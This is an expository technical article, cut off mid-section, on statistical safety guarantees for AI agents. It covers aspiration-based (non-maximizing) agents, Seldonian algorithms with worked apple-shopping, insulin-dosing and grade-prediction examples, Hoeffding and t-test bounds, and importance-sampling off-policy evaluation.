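# Statistical guarantees for agents that aim at a target return: Seldonian algorithms, off-policy bounds and safe policy improvement

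## What do aspiration methods guarantee, and what must be known first?

Aspiration-based agents are decision-making programs that bring the expected amount of some measured quantity to a chosen value or range, whereas conventional agents make it as large as possible. Their designers can prove that an agent hits its target if it has a correct model of how its environment responds to its actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act from experience, have developed statistical guarantees that don't require such a model. Seldonian algorithms return a learned policy, or way of acting, only if it passes a statistical test. High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy to bound the performance of another. Safe policy improvement replaces an existing policy only when the new one is unlikely to be worse. All three methods work from recorded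 data and accept a small, stated probability of being wrong. Whether data could replace the correct model that aspiration-based agents need is an open question.

Both literatures use the Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal one. The return is the sum of a measured quantity over one episode, and a policy's expected return is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the quantity is a reward, later rewards are usually discounted (they count for less), and the agent's task is to maximize the expected return. Heitzig (2024),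 in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* drops the discounting and, more importantly, the assumption that more is better. The quantity might be the global mean temperature or a client's body mass. He calls its sum the Total, which plays the same mathematical role as the return.

### Why aim at a target?

The case for aiming at a target starts from doubts about maximization. SatisfIA, the research project that Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, considers it unsafe to maximize an objective that departs from the outcomes people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this concern. In its model, a designer gives a highly capable agent a proxy reward that carries only limited information about the true one, and the agent picks whichever policy maximizes the proxy. The paper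 proves that under certain conditions the result falls below a safety threshold, although a random or very simple policy would have been harmless. The danger comes from the agent's skill at maximizing the wrong reward, and how quickly it sets in depends on the errors in the proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), when these errors have heavier tails than the true goal, selecting harder on the proxy first stops helping and eventually does harm.

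None of this proves that aspirations help. The theorem concerns maximizers, and Marklund and colleagues analyse a different remedy, limiting the agent's capability. They show that this can yield outcomes that are valuable as well as safe. Still, the theorem explains the appeal of an agent whose goal gives it no reason to push a quantity to its extreme.

An aspiration is the value or range into which the expected return should fall, so it also differs from a minimum standard. A satisficer accepts any expected return above a threshold and can therefore maximize without violating its goal, whereas an agent with an aspiration of 2.5 apples has failed if it averages six.

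### Feasible intervals

Heitzig's running example is a household robot that goes shopping for apples about once a week. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve, so with x apples in stock it sets the aspiration to 21 + (5 − x). The robot only needs to meet this target on average, because surpluses and shortfalls tend to cancel over many weeks if the apples don't spoil.

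A smaller version is easier to calculate with. The agent starts at home, where it can walk to the market, take the bus or stay in. Walking always gets it there. The bus reaches the market before closing time with probability 2/3; otherwise the agent comes home with no apples and the episode ends. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples and goes home. The return is the number of apples it brings back.

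Before acting, the agent works out a feasible interval for every state and every action: the range of expected returns that some policy can still reach from there. It does this by backward induction, starting at the end of the episode, where there is nothing left to gain and the interval is [0, 0]. Write $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $f(s,a,s')$ for the expected change in the measured quantity on that move. The upper ends of the intervals are then

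$$\overline Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[f(s,a,s')+\overline V(s')\bigr],\qquad \overline V(s)=\max_a\overline Q(s,a),$$

where $\overline Q$ belongs to an action and $\overline V$ to a state. The lower ends, $\underline Q$ and $\underline V$, follow from the same equations with a minimum in place of the maximum. These are the ordinary Bellman equations of reinforcement learning, which the agent solves once for a hypothetical maximizer and once for a hypothetical minimizer.

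For the apples, one pack gives [3, 3] and two packs give [6, 6], so the interval at the market is [3, 6]. Walking leaves that interval unchanged. Taking the bus multiplies both ends by 2/3, which gives [2, 4], and staying in gives [0, 0]. From home, any expected number of apples between 0 and 6 is feasible.

An agent with a correct model can meet a target if and only if the target lies in the starting state's interval. No policy has a higher expected return than the maximizer or a lower one than the minimizer, so the agent can't meet a target outside the interval. For a target inside it, the agent can choose at random at the start, with suitable probabilities, whether to maximize or minimize for the whole episode. With a target of 2.5, it would fetch six apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise stay in.

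Heitzig presents this recipe as a warning. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate could do so in expectation by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Guaranteeing an expected value is therefore easy on its own, but doing it by less drastic means is difficult.

### Carrying the aspiration forward

Heitzig's Algorithm 1 gives the same guarantee but is designed to avoid extreme actions. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ with a feasible aspiration $e$.

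1. For each action $a$, the agent clips $e$ to that action's feasible interval. The result, $e_a$, is $e$ itself if the interval contains it and the nearest end of the interval if not.
2. It picks an under-achieving action $a^-$, with $e_{a^-}\le e$, and an over-achieving action $a^+$, with $e_{a^+}\ge e$. Such a pair always exists when $e$ is feasible.
3. It takes $a^+$ with probability $p=(e-e_{a^-})/(e_{a^+}-e_{a^-})$ and $a^-$ otherwise. If both clipped aspirations equal $e$, any probability works, and Heitzig uses 1/2.
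4. Having acted and observed the next state $s'$, it computes the relative position of $e_a$ in the interval of the action it took, $\lambda=(e_a-\underline Q(s,a))/(\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a))$.
5. It gives $s'$ the aspiration at the same relative position, $e'=\underline V(s')+\lambda\,(\overline V(s')-\underline V(s'))$, and starts again from step 1 unless the episode is over.

The second step leaves the choice of actions open, and that is where secondary safety criteria can enter.

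At home with an aspiration of 2.5, clipping gives the following values.

| Action at home | Feasible interval | Aspiration after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | [3, 6] | 3 |
| Bus | [2, 4] | 2.5 |
| Stay in | [0, 0] | 0 |

Suppose the agent picks staying home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. It walks with probability (2.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 5/6 and stays home with probability 1/6. If it walks, it reaches the market with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack. On average it brings back 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

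The agent could instead pick the bus as the over-achieving action. The bus's interval, [2, 4], contains the aspiration of 2.5, so the agent takes the bus with certainty. The aspiration is a quarter of the way up that interval, and a quarter of the way up the market's interval, [3, 6], is 3.75. If the agent reaches the market, it therefore aims for 3.75 apples, to make up for the days when the bus fails. It buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. It reaches the market two times in three, so it averages 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

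Both plans meet the aspiration, as does the crude coin toss between maximizing and minimizing, but they lead to quite different actions on a given day.

| Plan | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Walk or stay in | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

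No plan ever delivers 2.5 apples, of course, and the guarantee does not limit the spread.

The agent clips in the first step, rather than rescaling there too, to keep this spread down. Heitzig gives the example of an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has an aspiration of one apple in total. With clipping, it buys on exactly one of the days. If it instead rescaled its aspiration to each action's interval, it would buy an apple with probability 1/2 each day and end up with zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The drawback of clipping is that an action whose interval does not contain the aspiration is assigned an endpoint of that interval, and after taking such an action the agent behaves exactly like a minimizer or a maximizer. This happens in a mild form to the walking agent above, which can only buy one pack.

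### The proof, and the step that needs a correct model

In every finite MDP without cycles, the algorithm's expected future return from any state with a feasible aspiration $e$ is exactly $e$. Once the agent has chosen an action with clipped aspiration $e_a$, its expected future return is exactly $e_a$. The proof of both claims works backwards from the end of the episode. At a terminal state, the only feasible aspiration is zero, and the future return is also zero. For an earlier state, assume that both claims hold for everything that can come after it.

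The choice between two actions is easy to check. The expected return is $(1-p)\,e_{a^-}+p\,e_{a^+}$, and step 3 picks $p$ so that this equals $e$.

The move to the next state takes slightly more work. By assumption the agent will achieve $e'$ on average from each successor $s'$, so its expected return after action $a$ is

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[f(s,a,s')+e'\bigr].$$

Substituting the formula for $e'$ from step 5 splits this into two sums, one for the lower ends of the intervals and one for their widths:

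$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[f(s,a,s')+\underline V(s')\bigr]+\lambda\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[\overline V(s')-\underline V(s')\bigr].$$

By the Bellman equations, this is $\underline Q(s,a)+\lambda\,(\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a))$, which equals $e_a$ by the definition of $\lambda$. That completes the induction.

The proof relies on a correct model in the first of those sums. The agent's real expected return averages over successor states with the environment's probabilities, but the feasible intervals, and hence $\lambda$ and $e'$, come from the model's probabilities. The sum simplifies to $e_a$ only if the two sets of probabilities agree and the expected changes $f$ are also right. The rest of the proof is algebra that holds in any environment. We call this result an exact guarantee: a proof that the expected return meets the aspiration, given a correct model of the environment.

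An agent with an inaccurate model can miss its target, as the bus example shows. Suppose the bus gets the agent to the market with probability 1/3, but the probability in the agent's model is still 2/3. The agent boards as before and, if it arrives, buys 3.75 apples on average. Its expected return is 1.25 apples, half of what the household asked for. If the bus never failed, the same policy would have an expected return of 3.75 apples. For a true arrival probability $q$, the expected return is $3.75q$, so the policy meets the target only if $q=2/3$.

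The algorithm does not detect the mistake, because each step is valid relative to the model and the agent never compares the apples it received with the apples it expected in order to adjust. With the right probability, it would have computed an interval of [1, 2] for the bus and found that the bus alone could not reach 2.5. It could then have tossed a fair coin between taking the bus, with two packs whenever it arrived, and walking for one pack. This mix averages 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.5. The error does not affect the plan that mixes walking with staying in, because that plan doesn't involve the bus, but an agent with the faulty model has no reason to prefer it.

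In *Reinforcement Learning*, designers usually do not have the true probabilities, which is the reason for learning a policy from experience. Heitzig deliberately sets that case aside and treats the problem as planning with a known model.

### Several quantities at once

Few household tasks can be judged by a single number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024; slightly corrected in February 2025) extends the method to any number $d$ of metrics. The return becomes a vector with one entry per metric, and the aspiration becomes a bounded convex set of such vectors, where convex means that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, an order for ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, at an average of no more than one euro per piece defines such a set. The agent must bring the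 vector of expected returns into the set. It never adds the metrics up into one score, so the aspiration set must include any trade-offs from the start.

With several metrics, the feasible interval becomes a many-sided body that can be hard to compute. Dima and colleagues avoid computing it by choosing $d+1$ reference policies for $d$ metrics and using the simplex whose corners are those policies' expected return vectors. This is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. The simplex covers only part of what is feasible, but they show that for any feasible aspiration, some choice of reference policies gives a simplex that overlaps the aspiration, which is all the guarantee requires.

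Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of its corners with exactly one set of weights, and these weights replace $\lambda$. When the agent moves to a new state, it applies the same weights to the corners of the new state's simplex to get a new point, and the linearity argument from the proof above still holds. The agent then places a copy of its aspiration set around this point, shrinking the copy if it does not fit.

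The procedure for choosing an action also generalizes to several metrics. The agent picks one candidate freely from all available actions and one further candidate in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit that candidate's simplex. It then solves a linear program for mixing probabilities that keep the average inside the original set, choosing the solution that gives the freely chosen action the highest probability. With a single metric, this reduces to mixing a free action with a counteracting one, much as in Algorithm 1, except that the aspiration can be an interval.

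If a metric equals 1 when an episode ends in a certain kind of state and 0 otherwise, its expected return is the probability of ending in such a state. An aspiration can therefore require that a desirable event have probability at least α and an undesirable one at most β. If a single-metric aspiration runs from some value up to the maximum, the agent starts out as a satisficer. It may not remain one, because the interval shrinks over the episode and its upper end can drop below what is still achievable. From then on, maximizing would violate the aspiration.

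The computation is manageable. Preparing an episode takes time proportional to the number of possible state-action-successor combinations, and each decision takes time linear in the number of actions and polynomial in the number of metrics, $d$. Dima and colleagues have not proved how long the search for reference policies takes, but in simulations with one to eight metrics and a thousand runs for each value of $d$, the average number of trials stayed below $2d+1$.

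The assumptions are again that the MDP is finite, acyclic and fully observed, and that the agent knows its transition probabilities. Acyclic means that the agent never returns to a state after leaving it. This restriction is mostly mild, since any task with a deadline becomes acyclic when the state includes the time. Full observation is a more demanding assumption, because an agent that mistakes one state for another will apply the wrong intervals. Known probabilities are the hardest requirement to meet. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent that can only sample its environment could learn approximate reference values, but the proof does not cover approximate values.

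### What a sample can show

Someone who does not know how often the bus arrives can still send the agent out and count apples. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the returns of $n$ episodes under one fixed policy with expected return $\mu$. Their average $\bar X$, the sample mean, will rarely equal $\mu$ exactly. A concentration bound is an inequality that limits how far it is likely to stray. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies when the episodes are independent and every return lies between a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $u$. For any $\varepsilon>0$,

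$$\Pr\bigl(\bar X-\mu\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(u-l)^2}\right),$$

and the same limit holds for the probability that $\bar X$ falls short of $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a short proof. For a positive number $k$, when the sum of the returns has a large deviation, the exponential of $k$ times that deviation is also large. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold, so a bound on the mean of the exponential also bounds the probability of a large deviation. Because the returns are independent, this mean is a product with one factor per episode, and a lemma shows that each factor is at most $\exp(k^2(u-l)^2/8)$. Choosing the $k$ that minimizes the resulting bound gives the formula.

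The samples must be independent here. The mean of dependent samples may never converge to the expected value, however many observations one collects. For example, someone who makes a hundred shopping trips during a single bus strike learns little about the bus in an ordinary month.

For practical use it helps to turn the inequality around. Let δ be the probability of error that one is willing to permit; 1 − δ is the confidence level. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a one-sided lower bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

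$$\mu\;\ge\;\bar X-(u-l)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

An upper bound has a plus sign instead. Replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$ gives both bounds at once with the same total probability of error. A certificate is a claim, computed from data, that a policy meets a constraint, made by a procedure that errs with probability at most δ. This probability describes the procedure, because the true mean $\mu$ is fixed and only the sample varies. At δ = 0.05, at most one data set in twenty, in the long run, would produce a lower bound above $\mu$.

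In the apple example every return lies between 0 and 6. If 100 independent trips average 2.5 apples, the 95% lower bound is 2.5 − 6 × √(ln 20/200), or about 1.77. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1.69 to 3.31. Computing these numbers requires no information about the bus, the market or the agent's reasoning.

The margin is wide because the formula uses only the range of possible returns, not how much they vary. Under the plan of walking or staying in, the average of 100 trips has a standard deviation of 0.11 apples, yet Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.73. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes. To estimate the mean to within half an apple on either side at 95% confidence, the household needs 266 trips, a little over five years of weekly shopping. Estimating it to within a tenth of an apple takes 6,640 trips.

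## What does a Seldonian algorithm promise, and how does it keep the promise?

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy fixed before the data were collected. A learning algorithm looks at the data first and then picks a policy, usually one that did well on them, so the bound may not hold for that policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues addressed this problem in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). They named their framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

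Someone who wants to keep a learning algorithm from doing harm usually adds a penalty for harm to its objective and guesses how heavily to weight it. Too small a weight has little effect, and too large a weight overrides the rest of the objective. Finding the right weight takes data analysis that a doctor or an admissions officer can't be expected to do. In the Seldonian framework, the user instead sets a limit on the harm, in units they understand, and a permitted probability of exceeding it. The algorithm's designer is responsible for meeting the limit.

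### The constraint

A Seldonian algorithm satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

- $D$ is the whole data set, such as the record of all the household's shopping trips, and not a single trip.
- $a$ is the learning algorithm, a function that takes a data set and returns a policy, $a(D)$.
- $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. A policy $\theta$ is acceptable if $g(\theta)\le 0$. If the household wants at least two apples per trip on average, then $g(\theta)=2-\mu(\theta)$, where $\mu(\theta)$ is the policy's expected return.
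- δ is the permitted probability of error.

The user chooses $g$ and δ without having to know the value of $g$ for any policy.

As with the bounds above, the data are the only source of randomness, but now the policy varies with them because the algorithm picks it from the data. Any given policy either averages at least two apples or doesn't. Suppose a thousand households with the same bus and the same market each record their own trips and run the same algorithm at δ = 0.05. We should expect no more than about 50 of them to get a policy that averages fewer than two apples. The constraint therefore applies to the algorithm rather than to any one policy. The designer has to make sure the algorithm satisfies it before the data arrive, and nobody can check that by inspecting a single policy the algorithm returns.

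The function $g$ may contain a probability of its own, which is easy to confuse with δ. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier that should miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. The 0.1% limits how many malignant tumours the classifier misses, while δ limits the probability, over possible training data sets, that the algorithm returns a classifier that misses more than that. A user can also impose several constraints, each with its own δ. The chance that at least one of them fails can then be as high as the sum of the δs, unless the user combines the constraints into a single $g$.

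Within these limits, the algorithm searches for a solution that does well on an ordinary objective, such as accuracy. It guarantees nothing about that objective, and an algorithm that satisfies the constraint counts as Seldonian even if a better one exists.

### From data to a policy

Many algorithms could satisfy the constraint. The usual design has three steps.

1. Split $D$ at random into candidate data $D_1$ and safety data $D_2$.
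2. Use $D_1$ to choose a single candidate policy $\theta_c$.
3. Run the safety test: from $D_2$, compute an upper bound on $g(\theta_c)$ that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, return $\theta_c$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" (NSF).

The 2019 regression algorithms put 20% of the data into $D_1$. The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, part of an online tutorial on the framework, uses 40%. The tutorial describes this choice as arbitrary, since the best split is an open question.

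The guarantee holds however the algorithm picks its candidate, as long as it doesn't look at $D_2$. A careless choice only makes it return NSF often. The policy with the best score on $D_1$ often fails the test, so the algorithm looks for the best policy among those it expects to pass. It predicts whether a policy will pass by applying the safety test's formula to $D_1$ with the sample size of $D_2$. These predictions can be too optimistic, because the candidate was fitted to the same data. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* corrects for this by doubling the margin in the prediction, and calls the correction a hack.

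Suppose the household tries out several shopping plans, chooses "walk or stay in" as its candidate, and then records 100 fresh trips under that plan. (The next section explains the extra steps needed to test a plan on trips made under a different one.) The trips average 2.5 apples, as in the earlier example, so the 95% lower bound is again 1.77. The upper bound on $g$ is therefore 2 − 1.77 = 0.23, and the algorithm returns NSF. The plan is acceptable, with a true mean of 2.5, but 100 trips with that average are too few to show that with this method. The household would need 216 trips with the same average, or an average of at least 2.74 over the 100.

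### Why the safety data must stay unseen

Suppose instead that the household skips the split and tests two plans, both slightly below the floor, on the same data at level δ. Each plan can pass by luck with probability up to δ. If no data set lets both plans pass, the chance that one of them passes can reach 2δ, and the algorithm will return the one that does. With $k$ unacceptable policies, the error rate can reach $k\delta$ (or 1, if that is smaller). If twenty such policies each passed independently with probability δ = 0.05, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

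The same problem arises outside the Seldonian literature. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that estimates the risk of many candidates from one data set and deploys the most aggressively optimized one that still looks safe. This procedure favours candidates whose estimates happen to understate their true risk.

Splitting the data removes this problem. Once $D_1$ is given, the candidate $\theta_c$ is fixed, so the bound computed from $D_2$ is as valid for it as for a policy chosen before any data were collected. The algorithm errs only if it returns an unacceptable candidate, since NSF counts as acceptable by definition. An unacceptable candidate has $g(\theta_c)>0$, and it can pass only if the upper bound lies below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. The probability of error is therefore at most δ for every possible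 $D_1$, and so at most δ overall.

The drawback is that the data in $D_1$ do not help to tighten the bound. An algorithm that only has to choose among a short list of $l$ policies can avoid this by testing all of them on all the data, each at level δ/$l$, so that the error probabilities add up to at most δ. With Hoeffding's inequality and 27 policies at δ = 0.05, the margin becomes about 1.45 times as wide, which is often acceptable. This approach does not help if the policies have continuous parameters, because then there are infinitely many of them.

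### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Because Hoeffding's inequality leaves such wide margins, most of the published experiments use Student's $t$-test instead. For $m$ independent estimates of $g(\theta_c)$ with mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper bound is

$$\bar g+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,m-1}$ is a quantile of the $t$-distribution, about 1.66 for 100 samples at δ = 0.05. This bound takes into account how much the returns actually vary. For the 100 shopping trips it subtracts about 0.19 apples where Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.73. The lower bound on the mean rises to 2.31 apples, and the plan passes.

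The formula is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples but can be badly wrong for small ones. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions of this kind. With only ten trips, there is a 16% chance that the agent walks every time and always brings home three apples. The sample then has no variation, so the $t$-test gives a lower bound of exactly three apples for a plan that averages 2.5. If the household's floor were 2.75, this unacceptable plan would pass the test 16% of the time, rather than the 5% the household allowed.

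The $t$-test can require far less data than Hoeffding's inequality. In a synthetic hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues predicted applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés and limited the difference between two groups' mean prediction errors to 0.1, on a scale from −3 to 3. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the version with the $t$-test needed about 10,000. Over 200 trials at each sample size, the Hoeffding version never exceeded the limit, and the $t$-test version exceeded it in less than the permitted 5% of trials.

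### Predicting grades

Thomas and colleagues tested quasi-Seldonian algorithms on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. The task was to predict students' grade point averages in the first three semesters of university from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The gap between the two mean errors was 0.27 to 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms had to keep this gap within 0.05 at δ = 0.05. Their measured gaps were between 0.01 and 0.03, though their squared errors were slightly larger than those of the standard methods, and they never returned NSF.

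This is good evidence that the constraint was achievable, but weak evidence about δ. The experiment left out one student at a time and trained on all the others, so its 43,303 training sets were nearly identical, whereas δ concerns what happens across different data sets. A more informative companion experiment drew 250 training sets of each size from the same records, predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and imposed five definitions of fairness in turn. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers violated each definition in fewer than 5% of trials at every size. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each failed on at least one definition. With small training sets, the Seldonian classifiers' reliability sometimes came with frequent NSFs and lower accuracy.

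### Dosing insulin

The reinforcement learning experiment was about insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, a patient injects a dose of insulin that depends on their blood sugar, the carbohydrates in the meal and two personal parameters. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The initial policy drew the two parameters at random each day from ranges like those a physician might set, and the algorithm could replace these with any of 27 narrower ranges. The constraint was that low blood sugar, weighted by its severity, must not be more prevalent than under the initial policy, again with δ = 0.05. Because there were so few options, the algorithm divided δ among the tests instead of splitting its data.

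In 200 trials for each amount of data, all on one simulated adult, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. An otherwise similar algorithm without the constraint often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning new policies after about one month of data and always returned one after five months. The certificate added little delay, because the unconstrained algorithm took roughly 75 days to bring its rate of unsafe policies down to 5%, and by then the quasi-Seldonian one was returning policies frequently.

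No failures in 200 independent trials puts the true failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Thomas and colleagues then repeated the experiment on all ten of the simulator's adults and again found failure rates below 5%, but they ran only 32 trials for each combination of adult and constraint. Even no failures in 32 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9%.

### What δ leaves open

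It is tempting to read δ = 0.05 as "a policy that passed the test is acceptable with probability 95%". The constraint does not imply this, because NSF counts as acceptable. Suppose the algorithm returns a policy in a fraction $r$ of runs. All of its errors fall within that fraction, so

$$\Pr(\text{unacceptable}\mid\text{returned})=\frac{\Pr(\text{returned and unacceptable})}{\Pr(\text{returned})}\le\frac{\delta}{r}.$$

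With δ = 0.05 and $r$ = 0.1, a thousand runs give 900 NSFs and 100 policies, and up to 50 of those policies may violate the constraint. If no acceptable policy exists, every policy the algorithm returns violates the constraint, but the guarantee still holds because the algorithm returns a policy in at most 5% of runs.

Real error rates are usually much lower than this worst case. In a toy regression task in UMass Amherst's *Plotting*, with δ = 0.1 for each of two constraints, the algorithm returned a solution in about 80% of runs once it had plenty of data. It violated each constraint in at most 0.5% of all runs, or about 0.6% of the runs that returned a solution. A low solution rate is a reason to distrust the policies the algorithm returns, but someone who runs it once, on the only data they have, can't see $r$. The Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for building these algorithms, estimates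 both the solution rate and the failure rate by running an algorithm many times on data sets of increasing size.

δ also does not limit how bad a failure is. A plan that averages 1.9 apples and a plan that averages none count equally as violations of a floor of two. The safety test does better than the constraint requires, because a worse plan is less likely to pass. With 100 trips and Hoeffding's inequality, a plan that averages one apple would pass less than once in ten million attempts. Conformal risk control, the method that Prinster and colleagues extend, takes the size of failures into account by keeping the expected loss below a chosen level on average over data sets. However, it allows the loss to exceed that level on many individual data sets if it is low enough on the others.

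The constraint covers only what $g$ measures. In the insulin experiment, the new policies often increased the time the simulated patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not limit.

### After "No Solution Found"

When Thomas and colleagues added a constraint on time spent with high blood sugar, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial on the original patient. This was the right answer, because each of the 27 options either violated the new constraint or did worse on the main objective. An NSF can mean that the request is impossible, that there are too few data, or that the candidate was a poor choice, and the output doesn't show which. More data help only if an acceptable policy exists. The user can also relax the limit or accept a larger δ. Trying one candidate after another on the same safety data adds to the probability of error with each attempt.

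Meanwhile, the agent still has to act, and the simplest option is to keep using an existing policy. The insulin patient keeps the physician's ranges, which satisfy the constraint automatically because $g$ measures the change relative to them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to language models and likewise lets the practitioner decide whether to go back to a base model.

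This works less well when the constraint is an absolute floor. If the shopping agent gets an NSF and stays at home, staying at home is itself a policy with an expected return of zero apples, so its $g$ is 2. The formalism assigns NSF a $g$ of at most zero, even though the household gets no apples. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable where the agent must make some decision other than NSF. For NSF to be safe in practice, the household needs a fallback policy already known to bring in at least two apples on average.

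## How can a policy's return be bounded from another policy's data?

The household in the last section had to follow a shopping plan for 100 trips before testing it. Nobody would test a risky insulin dose that way. Off-policy evaluation estimates the expected return of one policy, the evaluated policy, from episodes recorded under another, the behaviour policy. High-confidence off-policy evaluation turns this estimate into a bound that fails with probability at most δ.

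### Reweighting recorded episodes

Suppose the agent has been walking, taking the bus or staying in with probability 1/3 each, and buying one or two packs at the market with probability 1/2 each. The household wants to use this record to judge the bus plan from the first section. Under that plan, the agent always takes the bus and, if it reaches the market, buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4.

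The record contains too few bus trips, and too many of them end with two packs. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each episode an importance weight: the probability of the recorded actions under the evaluated policy $\pi_e$ divided by their probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. For an episode $\tau$ with $T$ steps and return $R(\tau)$,

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad X=w(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

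where $X$ is the importance-weighted return.

| Recorded episode | Probability | Weight | Apples | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arrives, one pack | 1/9 | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Bus arrives, two packs | 1/9 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Bus fails | 1/9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk or stay in | 2/3 | 0 | 0, 3 or 6 | 0 |

The weighted returns average (13.5 + 9)/9 = 2.5 apples, which is exactly the expected return of the bus plan.

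This works in general. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels, and $w(\tau)=\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_e)/\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)$. The mean of $X$ under the behaviour policy is therefore

$$\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_e)\,R(\tau)=\mu(\pi_e).$$

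An estimate whose mean equals the true value is called unbiased.

The household does not need a model of the bus, because the environment's probabilities cancel. If the bus arrives one time in three, the first two rows of the table each have probability 1/18, and the weighted returns average 1.25 apples, which is the plan's true expected return. The agent with the faulty model in the first section got this value wrong.

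The household does need to know the behaviour policy's probabilities, so the agent has to record them. The behaviour policy must also sometimes take every action the evaluated policy might take. If the agent had never taken the bus, every weight would be zero and so would the estimate. When returns can't be negative, such gaps can only make the estimate too low on average, so a lower bound remains valid, even if it is useless. The agent doesn't have to observe the full state, as long as both policies choose actions from what it does observe. This is an advantage over the aspiration guarantee, which fails if the agent mistakes one state for another.

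Reweighting makes the estimates noisier. Returns under the bus plan lie between 0 and 6 and have a variance of 4.25, while the weighted returns lie between 0 and 13.5 and have a variance of 23. If 100 weighted returns average 2.5 apples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of 0.85, compared with 1.77 for 100 trips under the plan with the same average.

### The long upper tail

A shopping trip involves at most two decisions, but in longer episodes the weights are products of many ratios and can become enormous. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, demonstrated this on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They recorded 100,000 episodes of 20 steps each under a mediocre policy, evaluated a modified version of that policy, and scaled returns to between 0 and 1.

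The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, and the largest possible value was about $10^{9.4}$. An episode would reach that maximum only if the two policies disagreed as strongly as possible at all 20 steps. Even a moderate disagreement at each step can produce a weight that large, since a ratio of 3 repeated 20 times gives about 3.5 billion.

With this range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about minus six million for a number known to lie between 0 and 1. Empirical Bernstein inequalities give tighter bounds because they use the sample variance, and they divide the range by $n$ rather than by $\sqrt n$. With a range in the billions, these bounds are still too loose to be useful.

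### Cutting off the tail

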